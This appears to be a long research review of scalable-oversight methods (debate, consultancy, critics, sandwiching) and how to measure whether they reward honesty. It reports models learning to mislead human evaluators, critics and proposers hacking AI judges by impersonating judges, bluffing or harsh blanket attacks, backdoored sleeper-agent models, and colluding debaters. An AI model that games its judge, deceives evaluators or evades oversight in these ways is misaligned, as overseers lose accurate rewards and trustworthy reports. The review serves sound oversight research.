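The measure uses logarithms, so it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06 also give 0.29, although they differ by only two percentage points. If the assistant earns a fixed reward for each accepted answer, the truth advantage, which is the difference between the two probabilities, describes its incentive better.

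Sudhir and colleagues used a squared-error score in their experiment instead of a logarithmic one, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero. Their formula then simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], which ranges from −2 to 2.

### When accuracy gives the same ranking

Accuracy and the agent score difference agree in one kind of debate, where two copies of the same model argue and, in each round, each writes its argument before seeing the other's. We treat the copy defending the true answer as the assistant when finding p(true), and the other copy as the assistant when finding p(false). The judge reads the same transcript in both cases, so if p(true) is p, then p(false) is 1 − p.

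agent score difference = log p − log(1 − p)

This increases with p, so a debate format that makes the judge more confident in the truth also gives the debaters more reason to defend it.

This reasoning fails if the second debater can read the first debater's new argument before replying, because the transcript then depends on which side speaks first. It also fails if one debater is a stronger model, because that model defends the truth in one case and the falsehood in the other.

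A commenter on *Open consultancy* gave the example of writing one plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. With a single adviser, the two arguments are made in separate conversations, so a judge who hears only one may accept it, whichever it is. In a debate, the judge hears both and has to choose between them.

Sudhir and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments were wrong to compare debate with random consultancy on accuracy. Their conclusion holds for the logarithmic version of their measure but not for the simple difference, p(true) − p(false). In both random consultancy and the debates just described, the judge's average probability for the right answer is one half plus half of that difference, so accuracy measured by this average ranks the two methods in the same order as the simple difference.

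The agent score difference is logarithmic, so it can rank procedures differently from the judge's accuracy. If a skeptical judge gives a lone adviser's answer a probability of 0.20 when it is true and 0.05 when it is false, the agent score difference is 1.39. It is also 1.39 for a debate in which the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.80. But the judge's average probability for the right answer is 57.5% in the first case and 80% in the second. The stronger objection to using accuracy concerns procedures like OpenTrust, where the assistant picks its own answers and is usually right.

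### A test on school mathematics

Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 grade-school word problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each. Sonnet, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 then argued for both the right and the wrong answers. The Claude models argued both with and without a calculator. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, without a calculator.

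One baseline was the judge working alone. The score for this baseline is what an assistant would gain by telling the truth if it were rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already believed. Another baseline was a simplified form of RLHF, in which the judge read one argument and could not reply. The last column of the table shows the gap between p(true) and p(false), calculated from each score with the squared-error formula.

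| Method | Agent score difference | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| One adviser, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate did best, but most of its advantage came from what the judge already knew. Working alone, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the right answer an average probability of about 81%. Debate widened the gap by only seven to nine points, and neither extra rounds nor speaking order made a significant difference.

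The low scores for advisers the judge could question are more surprising. After these conversations, the judge lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the questions gave the adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. However, these advisers also had different instructions from the debaters, so the questions may not be the only cause. The judge was also a small model, and people may react differently. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversation helped true answers more than false ones.

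All these scores are averages, so a method can score well overall even if on some questions the assistant does better by lying. Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also look at a method's worst scores. A single piece of insecure code that the judge accepts might be enough to let an AI system copy itself somewhere its developer can't control it.

### Arguing for a falsehood and believing it

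The agent score difference requires an assistant that will argue for either answer when told to. Sudhir and colleagues call this a key limitation, because the results hold only if current models can imitate a dishonest system reasonably well. The method also requires questions with known answers, and it may work less well on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, note that defending a false answer is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. They recorded four models' views on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, then had the models debate these topics before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. An assistant that believes its wrong answer may therefore be harder to catch than one that defends the same answer only because it was told to.

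The researchers also described to models a judge whose opinions conflicted with the models' own, then let the models choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side, which seemed likely to win, even though nobody had trained them on this judge's verdicts. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show how often a model would abandon a correct answer for the same reason.

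### When the adviser chooses its own answer

An earlier Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared advisers that were assigned an answer to argue for with advisers that chose their own. It covered nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension, and used about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser, and the judges were four models that are now old, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

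Debate beat random consultancy on every type of task. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate significantly helped only GPT-3.5. Debate reduced the accuracy of the weakest judge and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

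In open consultancy, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges found its answers about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. Because most of the answers were right, judges could be quite accurate with almost no truth advantage, which is close to OpenTrust in practice.

A correction to the study illustrates how accurate judges can be if they simply trust the consultant. A reader noticed that the weak judges would apparently have done better by just believing the consultant. The researchers then found that they had sorted the conversations by the wrong model's answers. After they fixed this, weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to roughly that of the consultant.

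Kenton and colleagues also tested *open debate*, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and an opponent defends the other. Judges were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the preferred answer was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong. If training had used these verdicts as rewards, debate would have reinforced fewer of the model's mistakes.

For the open versions, the researchers reused conversations with assigned answers, keeping only those where the assigned answer was the one the model would have given anyway. Any wrong answers in them were therefore honest mistakes. A consultant trained to be convincing might choose differently, but the study did not include one.

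Its closest equivalent to the agent score difference is a set of ratings like those of chess players. Each debater got one rating for defending true answers and another for defending false ones. Every debater's rating was higher for true answers, so the truth was easier to defend. This advantage grew slightly with the debater's skill on questions with a hidden article, but showed no clear trend on the others. These results are weaker evidence that skill favors the honest side than Khan and colleagues found.

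### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let both sides choose their own positions. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed. They exchanged arguments for two rounds, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

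The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 0.70 but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
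|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points.

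In the three pairings that improved, the main change was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. These approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, apparently as a share of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. Since most solutions were correct, this is a large change in how judges treated the wrong ones. Accuracy figures that the researchers later posted online imply that the share of wrong solutions that judges caught in the first pairing rose by about 28 points. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It had been too reluctant to approve solutions, and debate mostly helped it accept correct ones.

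The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judges did less checking of their own when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

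This is good evidence that a critic can produce more accurate labels. It is much weaker evidence about incentives, because no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen. The wrong solutions were honest errors, as in the medical trials that left the AI's advice unaltered. The agent score difference can't be calculated, because each problem has only one conversation, in which the proposer is either right or wrong. Comparing judges' approval of right and wrong solutions also means comparing easier problems with harder ones.

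Elasky and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer to avoid the weak baseline of random consultancy, and let the critic choose so that it would be a checker instead of an advocate. They wanted to improve the rewards that AI judges give during training, especially for work such as designing experiments, where no program can check the answer.

In an online discussion, a commenter objected that the researchers' method was an elaborate grading system and not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. They described a reward scheme for future training in which the proposer and critic compete when they disagree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. That last rule would work only on questions whose answers a trainer can already check.

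The objection matters because these judges may have relied heavily on the critic's honesty. In the three successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A review of transcripts found that the judges usually checked the solution themselves, but the published rates cover only correct verdicts. The researchers later wrote that much of the judges' behavior was probably rubber-stamping, since the judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. Those problems may also have been harder. If judges get good results by copying an honest critic, a dishonest critic could exploit that habit.

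In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The gain therefore came from a second opinion, and the rebuttals added almost nothing.

### AI models in place of human judges

All four of these studies used AI models as judges, which is much cheaper and faster than recruiting people. This works well for some tasks. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that some models' ratings of debate speeches matched human ratings as closely as the human raters matched each other, although strong models tended to give lower scores. But a model can agree with people about which speech is better and still be misled by different false claims.

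Models are often too accurate on their own to represent an uninformed person. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, most of the larger models were right 85% to 93% of the time before receiving any argument, while people were right about half the time.

Researchers can try to remove this advantage by instructing a model to hold a false belief, but the instruction may also make it less likely to change its answer. When Carro and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before a debate to 8.1% afterward. With a single adviser, it rose from 11% to 21%. Perhaps a debate always supplies an argument for the assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same kind of instruction, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates. A result from one model playing a mistaken person may therefore not hold for another model, let alone for people.

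Models acting as judges also respond differently to the strength of an adviser. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged better with a strong adviser than with a weak one, while strong and weak advisers influenced the small model Qwen2.5-7B equally.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models, the most of any study here, as judges of right and wrong answers. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rate at which judges rejected it by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Explanations written to persuade were no more effective, lowering it by 12.5 points. Of the answers that judges called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added and 10% when the added explanation gave no support for the answer.

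Models varied widely around this average. When judges saw an explanation, the rate at which they rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points for open-source models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers. So an assistant could have a strong incentive to lie to one model and a weak incentive to lie to another, even with the same questions and arguments.

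People have weaknesses too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on cognitive biases, judges who explained their verdicts in writing sided with the debater who had used a biased argument 62% of the time (121 of 196 verdicts). No type of evidence or reasoning they said they relied on protected them. All these debates had already swayed an AI judge, so people and models probably share some weaknesses, but the experiment would have missed any that only people have.

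How much these differences matter depends on who will judge the assistant. If an AI model will assign rewards in training, researchers should measure the agent score difference with that model, because its mistakes are the ones the assistant can exploit. They would have to repeat the measurement whenever the judge model changed. If people will judge, AI models can help rule out weak methods cheaply, but researchers have to measure the acceptance rates for true and false answers with human judges.

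## Assistants trained to win the judge's approval

The assistants that lied in the experiments above were instructed to, and they had little chance to learn which lies work. An assistant rewarded by a judge can learn this, because training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. It can do so even if nobody knows in advance what the judge fails to notice.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that raises the judge's acceptance rate from 60% to 90%. An experiment with 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of including the trick. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies the odds that an answer contains the trick by 90/60, or 1.5. After 18 rounds, more than half of all answers contain it.

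Training therefore tests incentives directly. If an assistant's reward rises while its answers get no better, it is *reward hacking*, which means it has found another way to earn the reward. The test works only if the assistant is free to tell the truth. Training that rewards only false answers measures how hard lies are to catch after the assistant has practiced lying, but not whether lying earns more reward than honesty.

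### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes models better at misleading people. They trained small language models on two tasks, then had people judge output from before and after training without knowing which was which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

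Training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human approval. The reading task used one reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot responses and another trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. In the programming task, a program received the reward if it passed the two easiest official tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

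Training raised approval in every case but barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

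The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the drop. Because the model in the first row was right about half the time before and after training, the truth advantage can be calculated from the error rate. That advantage fell from about 18 points to about 4. In the second row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

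The trained models produced output that passed the checks people tended to make. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, and its tangled code made the flaw hard to see. Evaluators were not careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the untrained model's (540 seconds).

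Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its output is flawed. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. Safeguards that catch models deliberately trained to deceive may therefore miss a model that misleads people as an unintended result of its training.

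### Flaws in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training on the reading task had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could only favor arguments that sounded right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

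They then repeated the training for the table's first row, using full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two rows. The programming task also had shortened inputs in about a third of cases, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect there.

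In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers replied that shortened inputs are common in practice. They had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read long documents.

The evaluators made real mistakes, whatever caused the training to go wrong. A model trained against a judge that couldn't check its answers learned to fool people, even though they could check them. But in the reading task, the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly too, while scalable oversight is mainly about assistants with more knowledge than their judges. The corrected run suggests that a model with the relevant facts can get more reward by being right if the judge also has those facts. The programming result is better evidence that training can exploit a real human weakness,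 because people do write only a few simple tests.

### A model trained to pass wrong solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to deceive a judge so that the judge could learn from its attempts. The model, from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, solved grade-school math problems in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the judge, a much smaller model called the *verifier*, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did so. The researchers then trained a new verifier on examples that included these solutions, and repeated this for several rounds.

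An ideal verifier would accept every solution from the helpful model and reject every wrong solution from any model of the same kind, including models trained to fool it. Its catch rate would be 100%. The actual verifiers fell short of this, but later ones generally took longer to fool when the researchers trained separate attackers against them. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the size of the model it checked, after the initial round no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

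People also checked the solutions, with at most 45 seconds for each. Over successive rounds, they became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky model's. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single wrong step, such as an equation that didn't match the problem's wording.

The sneaky model had trained against a small AI verifier and never against people, so what it learned had carried over to them. However, Kirchner and colleagues warn that the results for sneaky solutions come from a pilot study with design flaws. People's accuracy on these solutions also stayed fairly high, and they might have caught more mistakes with more time.

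The sneaky role can't show whether lying earns more reward than honesty, because the researchers rewarded it for being wrong. Another version of the experiment, which removed the roles and rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, comes closer. The researchers stopped each round once fewer than 20% of the model's solutions were correct. The model learned to give wrong solutions, though nobody had asked for them, because they were an easier way to win the verifier's approval.

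Retraining the verifier on these failures usually delayed the next collapse, and some larger verifiers eventually withstood the full 8,000 steps. This suggests that developers can strengthen the incentive a judge gives an assistant to be honest by training the judge on the false solutions that fooled it. They need correct answers to identify those solutions.

### Critics that had little reason to hide flaws

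Experiments with model-written critiques usually measure uplift, or how much the critiques improve people's accuracy. The critic is the assistant in these experiments, and the results are evidence about its honesty only if its training could have rewarded it for misleading people.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate critiques written by people. The models were not rewarded for leading a labeler to a particular verdict, so training gave them no incentive to mislead, even about the summaries that people had deliberately written to be misleading.

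Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models sometimes detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques. A dishonest critic could do this on purpose, although these models were not doing it to gain anything. Labelers would have trouble catching deliberate omissions because they would see no false statement to check.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes CriticGPT, a code reviewer that Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained with RLHF, partly on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. CriticGPT earned rewards for critiques that people were likely to prefer, so it could gain by reporting a convincing bug that didn't exist. It did invent some bugs, a weakness of such critics that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also notes. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and caught a similar number of real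 ones.

CriticGPT was not rewarded for getting faulty programs approved. To test the effect of that incentive, researchers would have to reward a critic whenever the reviewer accepts bad code, then see whether reviewers do worse with the critic than without it. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest using their sneaky model, which was trained to mislead, to write subtly flawed solutions for training critics.

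### Training models to debate

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI systems, but most of the experiments described above used models that had not been trained to debate. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, in which copies of a model debated each other and learned from the arguments that won. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge, another language model, could not read. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve the judge's accuracy, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers.

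That result suggests that training helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, at least when the judge had no access to the story. But the debaters could not choose which answer to defend, so the training could not show whether they would learn to choose the correct one.

Two studies from 2026 gave one of the debaters that choice. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to play both a proposer, which solved competition math problems, and a critic, which attacked the solutions. The judge was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of Qwen3-30B without this training. Training gave a higher reward to the proposer when the judge accepted its solution and to the critic when the judge rejected it.

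The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training the proposer without a critic but worse than training it directly on the right answers. With the stronger judge, the methods performed about equally, probably because that judge could recognize correct solutions almost perfectly. These results come from one training run per method, and the researchers had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the single-proposer prompts.

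Meanwhile, in the longer debate format, the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge by condemning every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge got worse. This is possible because the truth advantage can stay positive when the judge rejects most solutions, right or wrong.

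### Debate that slowed reward hacking

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses an AI model's judgments instead of people's. The proposer and critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the math problems on its own. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the share against.

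| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, AI judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, AI judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the AI judge alone and training on correct answers. More importantly, training with a critic kept the proposer's accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, so a developer who had no correct answers to compare against would not know when to stop training.

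The proposer that trained alone learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments within its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and zero when the truth advantage is zero. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic but held up for much longer with one, so debate preserved more of the proposer's incentive to be right.

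### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic also exploited this judge in preliminary experiments without a word limit. Its critiques grew longer, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment. They think training through debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

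This may partly explain why the judge held up better than in the study by Wells and colleagues, whose debaters could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn. Kenton and colleagues point to another difference, which is that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training and so had less left to learn about mathematics.

Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it earned more by attacking them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this as part of the design in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. Developers would use only the proposer's first answer after training, so only the proposer needs to be honest. The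 drawback of the limit is that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle flaw.

Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict did not work well either, because the critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to recognize correct solutions when it acted as the judge, so its difficulty was in persuading this judge.

A weaker judge made these problems worse. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply raised its accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, also found that extra rounds made judges harder to exploit. They simulated training by generating many responses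 and selecting those that did best, rather than retraining their debaters.

The two studies reached different results on whether the critic needs to improve along with the proposer. Gould and colleagues found that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than having no critic. The tasks and methods differed, so neither result settles the question.

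One experiment shows that prompting a model to lie can reveal little about how incentives affect it. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, then trained it in the usual way. With the normal judge, it learned to ignore the instruction because it could win more easily by solving the problem correctly, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. Prompting alone would have measured how well the model followed an instruction that the rewards soon overrode.

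### What training against a judge still misses

All the judges in the experiments by Wells and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues were AI models. In the studies by Wen and colleagues and by Kirchner and colleagues, people judged the output, but the training used automatic judges. In the human-judge experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters never trained against the people who judged them.

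Researchers train assistants against AI models rather than people partly because human judging takes so much time. A training run like those of Wells and colleagues uses 512 debates per step, or 51,200 over 100 steps. If a person took ten minutes to judge each debate, one run would need more than 8,500 hours of work. Training against an AI model and then testing on people takes far less human time, but it finds only the tricks that work on both. Training directly against people might find others.

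The math and programming tasks also had known answers, so the researchers could tell that reward hacking had occurred. On a question such as whether a research plan is sound, they might see only a rising reward. Judges may also find it harder to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones when they can't check the answer by calculation.

Even a perfect judge could miss a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Suppose an assistant recognizes training problems and answers them honestly, but lies about important questions once people rely on it. Because it never lies in training, it would earn the same rewards there as an honest assistant. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and found that this behavior could survive safety training. Kenton and colleagues tested only misbehavior prompted by instructions,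 and left misbehavior that a model has already learned to future work.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both debaters try to win, and that two misaligned debaters could collude. Their method assumes that training begins before the models are misaligned enough to collude. They suggest training models through debate first, then sometimes running full debates after deployment to catch bad behavior. These checks would still depend on the critic exposing the other model's bad behavior.

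## How gains in human accuracy came to be cited as evidence for oversight

Researchers can't directly test whether people could supervise an AI system that surpasses every human expert, because nobody could reliably grade its answers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed practicing on tasks where some people still know more than the model. In *sandwiching*, researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group match the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people with no medical training might use a language model to produce health advice, which doctors would then assess.

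The experts must not take part until that final assessment. Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should be used in training. If a technique works on many tasks without expert help, it may also work on tasks that have no experts.

The online discussion of the proposal touched on both accuracy and honesty. One commenter suggested measuring progress simply by whether people supervise better with a tool than without it (uplift). Another warned that a system might learn to look good to its supervisors without being good, and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. Cotra conceded that the proposed projects were not "specifically optimized for unearthing and correcting treachery", but argued that much of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary failures.

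### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version of the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model from Anthropic. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of reading questions that later appeared in many debate experiments. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story it was about.

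Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
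| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people scored 18 points higher on the exam questions and 28 points higher on the reading questions. They also beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks, which assisted people rarely do.

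Bowman and colleagues presented this as a sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models, but wrote that it did not justify relying on such conversations to oversee more capable systems. Participants had learned the right answer after every question, which real overseers could not do. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On the exam questions where their combined vote had the highest confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

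The experiment also gave the model no reason to deceive anyone. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that debate does, because one debater has to make the best case for a wrong answer, and that this would make sandwiching a harder and more realistic test.

Their result is easy to misread because they call a model *misaligned* if it can do a task well but does it badly when someone simply asks. A model can be misaligned in this sense without being dishonest. They took the higher scores of people with the model as initial evidence that the model had been misaligned, assuming that people had drawn out knowledge it was not using. A reader who takes "misaligned" to mean "deceptive" might conclude that non-experts had successfully supervised a deceptive model.

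### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent no messages, and less accurate when they restarted the conversation, which some had described as a way to cross-examine the model. Bowman's team found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

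This fits the simple strategy but doesn't prove that people used it. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so cross-examination could have helped even though long conversations ended in mistakes more often. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

The strategy could have produced a gain of the right size. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as participants did alone. If the same person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, the score becomes

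0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

That is almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people didn't know, so the close match is partly luck. But it shows that a person and a model can score higher together than either does alone without the person examining the model's reasoning.

This strategy gives some protection, since the person rejects every false answer to a question they know. The truth advantage is 43 points overall but zero on the questions they don't know, so a model that lied only on those would never be caught. The protection also weakens as the questions get harder. Suppose the person knows only 10% of the answers and the model is right 95% of the time. Together they score 95.5%, an uplift of 63 points, but the truth advantage is only 10 points.

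Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the reading questions. Participants could rarely have known these answers without help, since they didn't have time to read the story. Many asked the model for quotations or searched the story for details it had mentioned, so they could check its claims. The reading result is therefore better evidence of scrutiny, but only for tasks where the judge has the source text and can search it quickly.

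Readers could not have seen this difference from the accuracy figures alone. The same calculation for the reading questions gives a score of 72% to 77%, depending on how people prompted the model, and participants actually scored 76.8%.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions that participants were unlikely to know. In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than the people who consulted it (69%). Participants who first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%. According to an earlier version of the study, those arguments helped when the model was wrong.

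The main experiment gave people much more time to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

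Half the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the questions, and the difference was not significant. Participants who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

GPT-4's answers still appear to have helped participants a great deal, since participants' average estimates started close to 50%. With two options, though, a final accuracy of 74% could come from judges who accept 95% of right answers and catch 11% of wrong ones, a truth advantage of 6 points, or from judges who accept 85% and catch 41%, a truth advantage of 26 points. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong.

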